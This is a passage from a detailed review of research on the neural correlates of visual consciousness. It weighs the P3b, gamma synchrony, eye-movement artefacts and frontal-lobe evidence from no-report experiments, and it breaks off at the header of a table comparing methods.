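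All of these designs also infer awareness on one set of trials from answers about another. Cohen and colleagues assume that people saw as many faces while looking for rings as they did while reporting faces. The questionnaires after the phases show that people saw squares or faces, but not which ones they saw. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* also reports that people who say they noticed nothing can still do better than chance on questions about the stimulus.

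Some late activity can also remain when the P3b does not. In *Distinct electrophysiological correlates of low- and high-level visual consciousness*, Hense, Peters and colleagues (2026) had 85 people count rectangles crossing the middle of a screen while faint lines, arranged as a face, appeared and disappeared behind them. Some people knew nothing about the lines, some expected lines, and some expected a face. Afterwards, 32 said they had seen nothing, 23 had seen lines and 30 had seen a face. Compared with people who saw nothing, those who saw the face showed two extra positive waves, one over central and parietal scalp from about 350 to 450 ms and another, further back, until 600 ms. People who saw only lines showed neither.

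Hense and colleagues do not regard this as a P3b, because the groups did not differ at Pz, the electrode over the middle of the parietal lobes where the P3b is usually largest, but that depends on a narrow definition. The first of the two waves was largest at a neighbouring site, and a workspace theorist could call it a weak P3b, produced by a stimulus that people had little use for. But the people who saw the face also counted less accurately than those who saw nothing: their average error was 13 per cent, against 9 per cent. The face may have distracted them from the task, and a meaningful picture could prompt further thought even without an instruction. The researchers found no link between counting accuracy and the size of the waves, which makes distraction a less likely explanation but does not rule out Block's.

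### Decoding across time

If the P3b is not the trace of ignition, workspace theorists need another one. The best candidate in Dehaene's lecture comes from temporal generalisation, or decoding across time, a method that measures how long the brain keeps the same pattern of activity.

The method relies on a classifier, a program that learns to use the voltages across the scalp to tell two kinds of trial apart. Suppose the classifier learns from the recordings at 400 ms to distinguish trials with a face from trials with only a mask. The experimenter then applies it, without further training, to the recordings at other times, such as 300 or 500 ms. If it still works at 500 ms, the pattern from 400 ms is still present. If it fails, the pattern has changed, though a new classifier trained at 500 ms might still detect the face.

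Repeating this for every training time and every test time gives a square chart. When one pattern quickly gives way to the next, classifiers work only at the time they were trained on, and the chart shows a thin diagonal line. When a pattern lasts, classifiers trained at any time in that period work throughout it, and the chart shows a filled square. Patterns that each last a little while before changing produce a thick diagonal. Dehaene's theory predicts a briefly stable pattern, which he calls "metastable".

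Cohen and colleagues ran this analysis on all 40 of their participants. When people reported the faces, a late square appeared from about 300 ms after the face. It first appeared at the 50 ms mask delay, where people began to see the faces, and grew stronger at longer delays. When people did not report, only the thin diagonal remained, even for faces they would almost always have seen. This result counts against the lasting pattern as much as against the P3b. Decoding at 100 to 250 ms also worked to some extent at the 33 ms delay, where people reported only 4 per cent of the faces, so decoding a face from brain activity does not show that the person saw it.

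Dehaene relies instead on a reanalysis by Hutchinson, Dehaene, Slagter and Pitts, which they had submitted for publication when he gave the lecture. Pitts's earlier experiments did most to undermine the P3b. The four researchers decoded the recordings from three earlier experiments in which people were first unaware of a picture, then aware of it without reporting it, then aware of it and reporting it. According to Dehaene, a thick diagonal appeared after 200 ms in all three experiments whenever people were aware of the picture, even when there was no P3b.

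The two analyses may be compatible. The pictures in Pitts's three-phase experiments stayed on screen for 300 ms, whereas Cohen and colleagues showed faces for 8 ms before a mask appeared, and a longer stimulus could support a longer response. But a thick diagonal is weaker evidence of ignition than a square. Brain waves change gradually, so the pattern at one moment always resembles the pattern a few milliseconds later, and any slow signal will thicken the diagonal somewhat. The useful test is whether the thickness reaches the 100 to 200 ms that the theory specifies, for brief stimuli as well as long ones. The comparison with people who were unaware of the same pictures helps, although those people also attended less to the pictures.

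### Ignition without a task

Claire Sergent led the experiment that comes closest to showing ignition without a task. She and her colleagues (2021) played sounds of different strengths hidden in noise, in one session with a task and in another without, and measured how much the brain's response varied from trial to trial.

The reasoning works as follows. If awareness switches on, a sound at the threshold produces strong activity on some trials and weak activity on others. Let *p* be the share of trials on which activity switches on and *d* the difference between strong and weak activity. The switching then adds a variance of

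*p*(1 − *p*)*d*²

to the ordinary noise. This is zero when every trial is the same and greatest when *p* is one half. With the proportions of faces that Cohen and colleagues' participants reported, it comes to about 0.01*d*² at the shortest delay, 0.24*d*² at the middle one and 0.05*d*² at the longest. If activity instead grows smoothly with the strength of the stimulus, the variance has no reason to peak in the middle. The method needs no answer from the participant about any single trial, which is why it suits experiments without a report.

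Sergent and her colleagues found the peak from about 250 to 300 ms after the sound, both with and without the task. They estimated that the activity without a task came largely from the areas involved in reporting, except for frontal areas associated with executive control. They proposed that a perceived stimulus first enters a "global playground", where many processes can take it up, and enters the full workspace only when a task requires it. The result supports the idea of a sudden switch, but it fits less well with a theory that puts prefrontal cortex at the centre of awareness.

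Cohen and colleagues applied the same analysis to their face data and did not clearly reproduce the hearing result. Without a report, variability between 250 and 350 ms was higher at the middle delay than at the 33 ms delay, but not reliably higher than at 67 ms, so there was no clear peak. With a report, there was no sign of a peak. Vision and hearing may differ, or the masks may add variability. So far, the two experiments agree mainly on timing.

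### What Dehaene now claims

Dehaene's 2014 book listed the P3b among four signatures of conscious access, but his position has since changed substantially. In the lecture he says that Aru and colleagues were "completely right" that reporting adds processes that experience does not require. He now distinguishes conscious access, the minimal event by which a person becomes aware of something, from conscious processing, which is what the person then does with it. On this view the P3b marks conscious processing and may disappear when a stimulus is familiar, repeated or irrelevant. He still recommends it for finding residual consciousness in patients. Lozito and colleagues, however, wrote in April 2026 that the wave's appearance across the senses suggests it may serve as a general marker of conscious access.

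The revision matters because workspace theorists equate being conscious of something with having it available for use. People in the second phase could have reported the squares if asked, so the squares were available to them. The P3b therefore failed as a signature of consciousness by workspace theory's own standard, and this conclusion does not depend on assuming a richer experience that people cannot report.

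Dehaene argues that the result still supports ignition, because the N2 in Cohen and colleagues' experiment jumps with awareness even when nobody reports. Cohen and colleagues read their result more cautiously. The N2 lasts 50 to 100 ms and covers a limited part of the scalp, whereas ignition is supposed to be sustained and widespread. They place the N2 between the early exchange of signals in visual areas and the late global stage, and say that it may come from the parietal lobes, which would fit either kind of theory. Dehaene also says that either the N2 or the VAN can replace the P3b, but in this experiment the posterior wave failed the test that the N2 passed. There is good evidence that brain activity changes abruptly at the threshold of awareness without a report, but the scalp recordings do not show that this change is a broadcast or that it involves the prefrontal cortex.

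### A video game with occasional questions

The main weakness of the three-phase design is that it doesn't record which stimuli people saw. The Cogitate Consortium, the group of laboratories that jointly tested workspace theory and integrated information theory, designed its second experiment to address this. Its first experiment used only clearly visible pictures. Dehaene said in February 2026 that only the first had been published. Results of the second have so far appeared in conference presentations and in his slides.

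According to a conference abstract, *Two stages of processing for visual awareness*, participants played an engaging video game while faces and objects occasionally appeared in the background. On a third of the trials, the game stopped 500 ms after the picture appeared and participants reported whether they had just seen something. The researchers used these trials to train a classifier to distinguish brain responses to seen and unseen pictures, then used it to label the other two thirds, where participants gave no report.

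The pause matters because participants do not know during the first 500 ms whether a question is coming, so their brain response in that period is of the same kind whether or not they later answer. Dehaene reports that the VAN began at about 200 ms, followed from about 350 ms by a negative wave over the front and centre of the head together with a positive one at the back. The P3b came only after the question, when people had to use what they had already seen.

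Two features of the design limit what it can show. People who expect a question on every third trial have a reason to remember what they notice, so the pictures still have some relevance to the task. And the classifier labels an unasked trial "seen" when the brain response resembles those on trials where people said they saw the picture. Any difference between the two groups of unasked trials therefore partly reflects how the researchers sorted them. Trials with a question do not have this problem, so the late P3b on those trials is the firmer finding. The frontal wave began later than the 250 to 290 ms at which Cohen and colleagues measured their N2, and the published abstract and slides do not establish whether the two are the same.

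## Controls for eye movements and stimulus strength: gamma synchrony

Neurons in different parts of the brain respond to the colour, outline and motion of a seen object. Crick and Koch's "40 Hz hypothesis" held that these neurons bind the features into one percept by firing in step, and that this gamma synchrony is a correlate of seeing the object. Much of the early evidence came from animals. *Oscillatory Correlates of Visual Consciousness* describes an experiment in which each eye of a cat received a different image, and gamma synchrony in the visual cortex indicated which image the cat perceived. But Charles Gray and Wolf Singer had found strong gamma activity in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats in 1989, so local gamma activity could not be sufficient for consciousness.

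Researchers who study people have since used the word "gamma" for three different measurements:

- Scalp gamma power is the strength of the rhythms above about 30 Hz at an EEG electrode. Researchers calculate it trial by trial and then average, because the peaks of the rhythm fall at different moments on each trial and would cancel in an ordinary ERP.
- Gamma synchrony is how constant the timing is between the rhythms at two sites.
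- High-gamma activity is the proxy for local firing that electrodes inside the skull pick up. It need not involve a regular rhythm, and it does not show whether distant areas are working together.

The usual measure of synchrony is the phase-locking value:

PLV = |(1/*N*) Σ exp(*iθ*ₙ)|

Here *N* is the number of trials and *θ*ₙ is the gap between the two rhythms on trial *n*, expressed as an angle within the cycle. If the gap is 40 degrees on every trial, the value is 1. If the gaps on four trials are 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, they cancel and the value is 0. The formula does not include the strength of the rhythms, so two sites can have strong gamma power without any synchrony.

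### Upright faces and masked words

In 1999 Eugenio Rodriguez, Francisco Varela and colleagues published what looked like direct evidence of binding in people. They briefly showed ten volunteers Mooney faces, black-and-white shapes that usually look like a face when upright and like a meaningless pattern when upside down. They compared trials in which people saw a face in an upright picture with trials in which they saw no face in an inverted one. Gamma power rose in both cases, but more for faces, and peaked about 230 ms after the picture appeared. Synchrony between electrodes rose only when people saw a face. However, both the pictures and the percepts differed between conditions, and people pressed a button to report what they saw.

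In *Synchronization of Neural Activity across Cortical Areas Correlates with Conscious Perception*, Melloni, Molina and colleagues (2007) tried to separate local gamma from long-distance synchrony. Fifteen people saw a Spanish word for 33 ms between two masks, then judged whether a second word, half a second later, was the same. The brightness of the masks determined whether people could see the first word. They judged 94.5 per cent of the pairs correctly when it was visible and 52 per cent, which is chance, when it was not. In a separate test, an invisible word still made people about 15 ms faster to classify a second word from the same category.

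Visible and invisible words evoked similar gamma power at 50 to 57 Hz, but visible words produced more synchrony across the scalp between 80 and 130 ms. Their averaged voltages differed only after that. Melloni and colleagues proposed that a short burst of global synchrony lets a word into consciousness and triggers the later stages, including ignition.

They also considered volume conduction, in which tissue and bone carry the signal from one source to many electrodes and make them look synchronised. Such a signal would reach all the electrodes at the same instant, but the time lags they measured between electrodes varied widely. It should also have linked neighbouring electrodes most strongly, but distant pairs were synchronised more often.

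The difference in synchrony only just passed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.044), and the researchers chose which time periods and frequencies to test by searching the same data for an effect. This makes a false positive more likely. People also had to remember every word, so the design could not separate seeing a word from preparing to use it.

### A muscle spike that looks like a brain rhythm

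The most damaging finding for scalp gamma concerned the eyes. It depends on a chain of events that has nothing to do with rhythms in the brain:

1. People who fix their gaze on a point still make one or two tiny eye movements a second, called microsaccades.
2. The eye muscles contract at the start of each movement and produce a sharp voltage spike that reaches the scalp. A frequency analysis represents such a short event as a burst of power across many frequencies, mostly in the gamma range.
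3. A new picture suppresses microsaccades for roughly 50 to 150 ms. They then become more frequent than usual, at about 200 to 300 ms.
4. The spikes fall at slightly different moments on each trial, so they largely cancel in the averaged voltage. Power is never negative, so it does not cancel, and the average shows a smooth hump of gamma at 200 to 300 ms.

In *Transient Induced Gamma-Band Response in EEG as a Manifestation of Miniature Saccades*, Yuval-Greenberg, Tomer and colleagues (2008) recorded EEG and eye movements together. In single trials, the brief gamma response was tightly locked in time to the start of tiny eye movements. In a follow-up with eight people looking at pictures of objects, the response disappeared when they kept only trials with no eye movement in the relevant period.

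What people see and do affects how often they make microsaccades. A difference in scalp gamma between seen and missed faces may therefore only reflect more eye movement after seen faces. The difference could reliably track perception even if the signal came from the eye muscles.

*Finding Gamma* (2008), a commentary in the same issue of *Neuron*, asked whether EEG can measure gamma synchronisation at all. Yuval-Greenberg and colleagues more narrowly rejected the brief, broadband scalp response as a sign of neural rhythms, and did not dispute the gamma rhythms that other methods had shown. Eye movements contaminate recordings from inside the skull much less than scalp recordings, but can still affect them.

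The 1999 result with Mooney faces is vulnerable to this problem. An EEG voltage is always a difference between an electrode and a reference, and Rodriguez's team had placed the reference on the nose, close to the eyes. A spike at the reference appears in every channel at the same moment, so it looks like synchrony. Trujillo, Peterson and colleagues (2004) had found this problem in *EEG phase synchrony differences across visual perception conditions*, when they repeated the experiment with 12 students and added scrambled faces. They reproduced the original result with the original analysis, but between 200 and 250 ms the spikes occurred on 23 per cent of trials with a seen face, 20 per cent with an inverted picture and 18 per cent with a scrambled one.

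When Trujillo and colleagues mathematically removed the influence of the nose electrode, the spikes disappeared, but faces still produced more synchrony than inverted pictures. This difference disappeared only when they also changed how they chose the frequency to analyse. The original method analysed all the pictures at the frequency where each person's gamma power peaked for seen faces. When the researchers chose the best frequency separately for each kind of picture, all three kinds produced similar synchrony. However, taking the highest value in each condition also selects for noise and could hide a modest difference. The experiment therefore leaves the 1999 claim without reliable support but does not show that it is false.

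Eye movements explain the 2007 result with masked words less well. The synchrony appeared 147 to 197 ms after the first mask came on, before microsaccades usually rebound. More frequent eye-movement spikes should also have raised gamma power, but gamma power did not differ between visible and invisible words. The 2007 result is still weak because of its statistics and its memory task.

### Gamma that depends on the task

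Pitts and colleagues also measured scalp gamma in the hidden-square experiments that undermined the P3b as a signature of consciousness. They found a rhythm at 30 to 40 Hz over the back of the head, about 400 ms after each square appeared. It was probably not an eye artefact, because it came later and covered a narrower range of frequencies than the response to microsaccades, and it was absent from the electrodes beside the eyes.

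When people had to examine the squares, gamma was 0.29 µV higher for squares than for random lines among those who had at first missed the squares, and 0.19 µV higher among those who had noticed them from the start. When people were aware of the squares but did not need them for the task, the differences were 0.02 and −0.02 µV.

In the second experiment, which used rectangles and red lines, the difference shrank from 0.15 to 0.05 µV when the rectangles became irrelevant but remained statistically reliable. The researchers nevertheless describe gamma as absent for irrelevant shapes, because the response to irrelevant rectangles did not by itself differ from zero. A weak link between gamma and awareness remains possible, although most of the response depended on the task.

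In the third experiment, gamma, unlike the P3b, was equally strong for every shape, no matter how little the shape resembled the target. Pitts and colleagues suggest that this gamma reflects holding the shape in working memory, and that the P3b reflects what people then do with it.

### Stronger evidence or a familiar picture

Recordings from inside the skull avoid most of the contamination from eye muscles. In 2009 Lior Fisch, Rafael Malach and colleagues recorded from 11 patients who tried to recognise masked pictures. When a patient recognised a picture, sites in the higher visual areas that responded most strongly to one category, often faces, showed a sharp rise in local gamma power, starting about 150 ms after the picture appeared. The researchers interpreted this as ignition within the visual cortex that did not require the frontal lobes. But the rise might equally have been a prerequisite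 of recognition, because a picture that the visual cortex happens to process well is more likely to reach awareness.

Aru, Axmacher and colleagues (2012), in *Local Category-Specific Gamma Band Responses in the Visual Cortex*, tested this by helping people see the person in a photograph in two ways. Six patients saw each photograph, covered in visual noise, for 150 ms, then said whether it showed a man or a woman and whether they had seen a person at all. The researchers either reduced the noise or showed the patients half of the pictures beforehand without noise, twice for three seconds each. Both methods raised the share of "seen" answers by similar amounts, in the patients and in 24 healthy volunteers.

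Seven of the 62 recording sites responded more to pictures with a person than to pictures of the background alone. Aru and colleagues compared high-gamma activity at these seven sites:

| Comparison | Sites with a reliable difference |
|---|---|
| Less noise versus more noise | 6 of 7 |
| Familiar versus new picture | 0 of 7 |
| "Seen" versus "not seen", at the same noise level | 5 of 7 |

They reasoned that a correlate of an experience must be present however the experience comes about. Familiarity made people see persons more often but did not increase gamma, so they concluded that gamma could not be the correlate. They regarded gamma as unconscious local processing that makes seeing more likely.

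The argument assumes that familiarity changed what people saw, but it might instead have changed what they were willing to report. Someone who remembers a man standing by a door may answer "seen" on the basis of a smudge in the right place. Stockart and colleagues raise this possibility, which would mean that gamma could still be a correlate of consciousness. Aru and colleagues had argued that familiarity did improve perception, because they had asked about perception, not memory, and because eight volunteers who rated visibility on an 11-point scale showed the same pattern. But ratings on a finer scale are still reports, and expectations can shift them too.

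Patients almost never claimed to see a person in background pictures, but this control is inconclusive because they had not seen those backgrounds before. A better control would show familiar scenes with the person removed. Correct answers about the person's sex would also be inconclusive, since patients could remember the answers.

The failure to find an effect of familiarity is also weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers calculated that they had about a 90 per cent chance of detecting a 30 per cent change in gamma. But if familiarity turned a fifth of the trials from missed to seen, and seeing a person raised gamma by half, average gamma would rise by no more than 10 per cent, which the test could easily miss. The comparison with noise is stronger evidence. If gamma depended only on whether people saw a person, familiarity and noise should have changed it equally. They did not,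 so gamma must follow the strength of the sensory evidence to some extent. It could still follow awareness as well, as the last row of the table suggests.

Another possible explanation is that familiar pictures evoke weaker responses, which could hide an increase caused by awareness. Aru and colleagues considered this unlikely because repeating degraded pictures usually strengthens responses.

Perry (2016), in *The visual gamma response to faces reflects the presence of sensory evidence*, reached a similar conclusion without using familiarity. He recorded MEG from 25 people while they looked for faces in scrambled pictures. Gamma in the visual areas on the underside of the occipital and temporal lobes changed with the amount of face information. On 200 trials at the threshold, he found no reliable difference in gamma between pictures in which people saw a face and those in which they didn't.

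### Recordings over the face areas

Later recordings from inside the skull favour a closer link with awareness, at least for faces. Stockart and colleagues review several of them:

- In five patients, experimenters kept faces out of awareness by continuous flash suppression. The patients said which of two intervals had contained the face and rated its visibility on a four-point scale. High-gamma activity in the fusiform gyrus, which includes areas selective for faces, followed these ratings more closely than it followed the strength of the image.
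- In four patients who looked for faint faces, high-gamma activity at face-selective sites was stronger for faces they reported. Its size and timing were also related to how accurately and quickly they responded.
- In 29 patients, Stockart and colleagues ran the same sequence of faint faces three times. Patients pressed a button at once, responded after a delay, or made no report. A classifier trained on the immediate reports could tell stronger from weaker faces in the no-report run, but only from activity in the ventral visual cortex, on the underside of the brain. It failed with activity from parietal and frontal areas.

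The experiment with 29 patients makes it unlikely that high-gamma activity over the face areas is merely a consequence of reporting, but the activity could still be a prerequisite for consciously seeing a face. Without reports, the researchers could only compare stronger with weaker faces and assume that people saw the stronger ones more often. A classifier trained to recognise seen faces may therefore have partly learned to recognise strong ones. The ratings from five patients address stimulus strength more directly, but they are reports. No single experiment in this group rules out the effects of both reporting and stimulus strength.

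The link between high-gamma activity and awareness also does not hold for every stimulus. In *Intracranial spectral amplitude dynamics of perceptual suppression*, nine patients watched a ring whose contrast kept changing. The same ring was visible after a fainter one and invisible after a stronger one. High-gamma activity rose when the ring became invisible, including in the fusiform gyrus. The patients were waiting to report when the ring disappeared, so its apparent disappearance may have caught their attention.

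Synchrony between areas, the original proposal, has had fewer strict tests. *Neuronal integration in visual cortex elevates face category tuning* (2012) found that visible and invisible faces evoked similar face-specific responses, but only visible faces changed the synchrony of rhythms and strengthened the connections between higher and lower visual areas. This fits the idea that awareness depends on communication between areas. But Gaillard and colleagues, using electrodes inside the skull, found long-distance synchrony in the beta band, which is slower than gamma, and the Cogitate Consortium later failed to find the lasting synchrony in posterior cortex that integrated information theory predicted. Stockart and colleagues point out that the implanted-electrode studies linking synchrony to seen stimuli had all required participants to give a report. Aru and colleagues wanted to know whether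 synchrony would rise with both familiarity and clearer pictures, which local gamma did not, but their electrodes covered too little of the brain to test this.

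## Brain imaging and implanted electrodes: frontal cortex

The face areas are towards the back of the brain, so even a close link between them and awareness does not show whether awareness also needs the frontal lobes, as workspace theory and most higher-order theories hold.

Early fMRI studies supported a role for frontal cortex in consciousness. Visible words activated prefrontal cortex in the 2001 masking experiment, and in 1998 Erik Lumer and colleagues found frontal and parietal activity when perception switched during binocular rivalry. But participants were also using what they saw, either to silently name the words or to report the switches.

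### Rivalry without button presses

Frässle, Sommer and colleagues (2014), in *Binocular rivalry*, compared rivalry with and without people reporting what they saw. They showed one eye a striped pattern drifting left and the other a pattern drifting right. When people watch a moving pattern, their eyes slowly follow it and then jump back, a reflex called optokinetic nystagmus, so the direction of the slow movement shows which pattern a person is seeing. According to *The No-Report Paradigm* (2022), the researchers first checked this measure against people's own reports. They also used pupil size, because the pupil narrows when a person sees the brighter of two rival pictures and widens when the darker one takes over.

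Volunteers in the scanner watched either real rivalry or a replay, in which the display itself changed from one pattern to the other. They either reported the changes or just watched. For reporting and for watching separately, the researchers calculated

rivalry activity − replay activity

This difference was substantial in the frontal lobes when people reported what they saw, but it almost disappeared when they only watched, as *The exclusionary approach to consciousness* (2023) describes. Frässle and colleagues concluded that the frontal activity came from reporting and introspection, not from rivalry itself.

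The subtraction limits what this result can show about awareness. People also consciously see the pattern change during a replay, so the subtraction removes any frontal activity that accompanies each new conscious content. It leaves only what rivalry adds to an ordinary visible change, such as the process that starts the switch. Marnix Naber, who took part in the experiment, later accepted much of this criticism. In *Is the Frontal Lobe Involved in Conscious Perception?*, Naber and Brascamp (2015) called the original conclusion "a bit audacious" and limited it to the brain activity that accompanies switches. Frontal cortex might still represent what a person sees between switches.

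Two ridges of the frontal lobe, the right superior and right inferior frontal gyri, still responded to switches when people did not report them. Zaretskaya and Narinyan (2014), in *Introspection, attention or awareness?*, suggested that reduced attention could also explain the decline elsewhere, since people with nothing to report may pay less attention to the switches.

Safavi, Kapoor and colleagues (2014), in *Is the frontal lobe involved in conscious perception?*, objected that neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex of monkeys follow what the animal sees even when it makes no report. They also pointed out that fMRI and electrodes had produced conflicting results about whether the primary visual cortex follows perception. Researchers resolved that conflict only by using both methods on the same subjects during the same task.

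### Switches that nobody notices

Brascamp, Blake and Knapen (2015), in *Negligible fronto-parietal BOLD activity accompanying unreportable switches in bistable perception*, removed the report in a different way. They gave the two eyes different inputs and showed that perception switched between them, but made the switches too inconspicuous for people to report. The frontal and parietal fMRI responses that normally accompany switches nearly disappeared. Brascamp and colleagues concluded that these responses result from switches rather than cause them.

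This is good evidence that perception can switch without a large frontal response. It is weaker evidence against a frontal role in awareness, because a workspace theorist can argue that these people's awareness did not change. If they could not tell that a switch had happened, no new content became available to them, so the theory predicts no ignition.

Other recordings suggest that some frontal activity comes before a switch. Gelbard-Sagiv, Mudrik and colleagues (2018), in *Human single neuron activity precedes emergence of conscious perception*, recorded single neurons in nine epilepsy patients during rivalry. Neurons in the medial frontal lobe, on its inner surface, changed their firing about two seconds before the patients' perception switched, and neurons in the medial temporal lobe did so about one second before. Neither group's firing changed so early when the picture on the screen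 really changed.

The frontal neurons did not signal which picture was about to appear, so they cannot be the correlate of seeing it. They may help trigger the switch, which would make them a prerequisite for seeing the new picture. This result does not directly contradict the findings of Brascamp and colleagues, because the scanner may miss a small change in a few neurons, and the patients, unlike the volunteers in the scanner, were reporting switches they noticed.

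### Patients with frontal damage

In October 2017 the *Journal of Neuroscience* published two opposing articles on the frontal lobes. Boly, Massimini, Koch, Tononi (the founder of integrated information theory) and colleagues argued for the back in *Are the Neural Correlates of Consciousness in the Front or in the Back*. Brian Odegaard, Robert Knight and Hakwan Lau, a leading higher-order theorist, replied in *Should a Few Null Findings Falsify Prefrontal Theories of Conscious Perception?*

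Boly and colleagues relied first on people who had lost large parts of both frontal lobes. Patient A, who had most of both removed by a surgeon, toured a neurological institute with two distinguished neurologists, and for more than an hour neither noticed anything unusual. Patient KM lost nearly all of the prefrontal cortex on both sides in an operation for epilepsy, and his IQ rose afterwards. Damage further back, however, can remove a specific kind of experience. People with damage to the right fusiform face area may be unable to recognise faces, and damage in the occipital lobe can leave people unable to see colour.

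Electrical stimulation during surgery gave similar results. Stimulating the visual cortex makes people see flashes, and stimulating the right fusiform gyrus disrupts their perception of faces. Stimulating most sites in the frontal cortex changes no particular experience, although surgeons have occasionally evoked hallucinations there, and a feeling of determination in the anterior cingulate cortex. But if prefrontal neurons with different roles lie close together, a current that drives all of them at once may produce no recognisable experience, so the lack of an effect is weaker evidence against a frontal role in consciousness than it seems.

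Odegaard, Knight and Lau replied that patients with large frontal lesions on both sides often cannot answer questions meaningfully, so it is hard to find out what they experience. They also noted that people with extensive damage to the parietal and occipital lobes still act purposefully. If purposeful behaviour after damage to a brain region is enough to show that the region is unnecessary for consciousness, the same reasoning applies to the back of the brain.

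Patients with smaller lesions can take part in experiments, which provide more controlled evidence. Del Cul, Dehaene and colleagues (2009), in *Causal role of prefrontal cortex in the threshold for access to consciousness*, tested 15 people with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex, using masked digits much like those in their earlier study. The patients needed a longer delay between digit and mask before they reported seeing the digit, especially if the damage was at the front of the left hemisphere. Directing their attention with cues did not remove the difference. The damage affected their reports of seeing the digit more than their accuracy in judging it.

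The result supports a causal role for prefrontal cortex, which recordings alone cannot establish. But the role may be modest, because the patients still saw the digits once the delay was long enough. Boly and colleagues therefore class these frontal regions as a background condition that affects how easily a stimulus reaches awareness. A workspace theorist can reply that the lesions were partial and the rest of the network kept working, but more weakly. The lesions also affected reports more than accuracy, which could mean that the patients saw as much as before but had become more reluctant to say so.

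Odegaard, Knight and Lau cite two further studies, one of magnetic stimulation of the prefrontal cortex and one of patients with damage to the front of it. Both measured how well people's judgments about their own perception matched their performance. Odegaard and his colleagues count a loss of accuracy in these judgments as an impairment of subjective experience, which follows if a higher-order theory is true. Otherwise a person might see normally but be a poor judge of how well she sees.

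### What an average can hide

Odegaard, Knight and Lau's main argument about brain imaging is that it can miss changes in prefrontal activity because of how neurons there represent information. Neighbouring prefrontal neurons often respond to different things, and many respond to a mixture of stimulus, task and choice. An fMRI scanner measures the combined demand for blood of hundreds of thousands of neurons. For example, 100 neurons in one patch might all fire ten times a second while a person misses a face. When she sees it, 50 might speed up to 15 and the other 50 slow down to 5. The average is ten in both cases, so the scanner would show no change even though every neuron had responded.

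Boly and colleagues had also used Neurosynth, a tool that pools thousands of imaging studies and estimates which topics go with activity at a given spot. Activity in the fusiform face area strongly predicted that a study was about faces (probability 0.88). Activity at the frontal spot that studies of consciousness most often reported was a better predictor of the terms "phonological" and "task" than of consciousness. Odegaard, Knight and Lau objected that pooling studies cannot recover a signal that the method misses in each of them, or one that researchers found but did not emphasise. They cited an EEG study of dreaming, co-written by some of Boly's co-authors, in which a significant prefrontal result received little attention.

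Later fMRI experiments partly support this argument. Hatamimajoumerd and colleagues (2022), in *Decoding perceptual awareness across the brain with a no-report fMRI masking paradigm*, showed people visible and masked pictures, with and without asking them to report what they saw. Visible pictures raised average activity in the frontal lobes only when people reported. But even without a report, a classifier using the pattern of frontal activity across many small patches could still distinguish visible from invisible pictures. With only the averages, the experiment would have looked like evidence against a frontal role.

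The surviving pattern may not be a correlate of awareness. The masks made the pictures visible or invisible, so the classifier may have learned how strongly a picture drove the brain. People may also have kept thinking about the pictures they could see, which is Block's bored monkey problem.

Dellert and colleagues (2021), in *Dissociating the neural correlates of consciousness and task relevance in face perception*, used Pitts's three-phase design and recorded EEG and fMRI together. When faces were irrelevant to the task, awareness of them was associated mainly with activity in the fusiform gyrus and early negative waves on the scalp, with a smaller effect in prefrontal cortex. When the faces became relevant, activity spread widely through frontal and parietal areas and a large P3b appeared. The task therefore explains most of the frontal activity in earlier experiments, but apparently not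 all of it.

Kronemer, Aksen and colleagues (2022), in *Human visual consciousness involves large scale cortical and subcortical networks*, found that more activity remained when people gave no report than Dellert and colleagues had. They scanned 34 people who always reported whether they had seen a faint face and 65 who did so for only some faces. For the other faces, they trained a classifier to judge from pupil size, blinks and eye movements whether the person had seen the face. Early responses in the primary visual cortex and fusiform gyrus were similar with and without a report. So were changes in parts of the frontal lobes and in deeper structures, including the thalamus, a relay station in the middle of the brain.

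The sorting method could produce some of this agreement. The pupil widens when people become more alert, so a classifier that relies on pupil size will tend to label trials as "seen" when alertness rose. The networks that control alertness and attention would then differ between "seen" and "unseen" trials even if they had nothing to do with seeing the face. The researchers found much the same networks after removing the fMRI changes linked to eye movements, but this does not remove changes that come from alertness.

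### Electrodes in the frontal lobes and thalamus

Electrodes inside the skull can also show when frontal activity starts. Stockart and colleagues review three experiments in which one research group showed patients with epilepsy faint striped patches and made them wait 650 ms before they could prepare an answer.

- In six patients, most of whose electrodes were in prefrontal cortex, the region responded more strongly to patches they reported seeing, whatever the contrast of the patch.
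- In nine patients, the times at which lateral prefrontal sites began to distinguish seen from unseen patches fell into two clusters. The researchers proposed that the earlier cluster reflects awareness and the later one post-perceptual processing.
- In five patients with electrodes in the thalamus as well, all the recorded parts of the thalamus distinguished seen from unseen patches, some from about 200 ms. The medial and intralaminar nuclei, groups of cells near its centre, responded earliest and most strongly. Activity there predicted later activity in lateral prefrontal cortex better than the reverse.

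The delay rules out preparation of a particular movement as an explanation for the responses, which earlier intracranial studies could not do. However, a patient can decide "I saw it" as soon as the patch appears and remember the decision until the answer is due. Stockart and colleagues suggest that the prefrontal responses may be among the sources of the P3b. The two clusters can also be interpreted in more than one way, because an early decision would produce an early response. No one in these experiments watched the patches without having to report them.

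The findings in the thalamus do not clearly favour either side. Kronemer and colleagues had also found a difference between seen and unseen faces in the thalamus of seven patients, starting at about 250 ms, after the VAN and before the P3b on the scalp. Workspace theorists include loops between thalamus and cortex in their network, so thalamic activity that precedes cortical activity fits their theory. But if the thalamus is a gate that lets some stimuli into awareness, as the third experiment's researchers suggest, its activity could be a prerequisite for awareness, with the correlate somewhere else.

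The 29-patient experiment with faint faces included a run without reports, in which the classifier failed on frontal and parietal activity. This is the strongest recent evidence against a frontal role in consciousness. The same classifier had worked in those regions when patients gave a delayed report. The frontal signal therefore seems to depend on having to answer, though it does not depend on pressing a button immediately.

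*Cortical evidence accumulation for perceptual experience occurs irrespective of reports*, the 2025 paper on the experiment, reports that when patients answered immediately, activity in the visual cortex, the inferior frontal cortex and the anterior insula (a fold of cortex beneath the inferior frontal cortex) had the features of a process that collects evidence until there is enough for a decision. This suggests that the frontal activity might be involved in deciding on an answer. When patients have no answer to give, the visual cortex may continue to collect evidence about the face, while the frontal areas may not be needed because no decision is required.

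Stockart and colleagues nevertheless warn against treating the frontal failure as evidence that frontal cortex has no signal of awareness. The no-report run compared stronger with weaker faces rather than seen with unseen ones. If people saw 70 per cent of the stronger faces and 40 per cent of the weaker ones, a frontal signal that follows awareness alone would differ between the two sets by only 30 per cent of its full size. A comparison of averages would need about eleven times as many trials to detect that difference as it would to detect the difference between seen and unseen faces. People with no task may also attend less and see fewer faces. The test favours visual cortex, which responds more to a stronger image even if the person does not see it.

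### What a missing frontal signal can rule out

A negative result rules out only the kinds of activity that the method could have detected. The table lists the kinds that each method in these experiments could detect.

| Method | What one measurement reflects | What a missing frontal signal can rule out |
|---|---|---|
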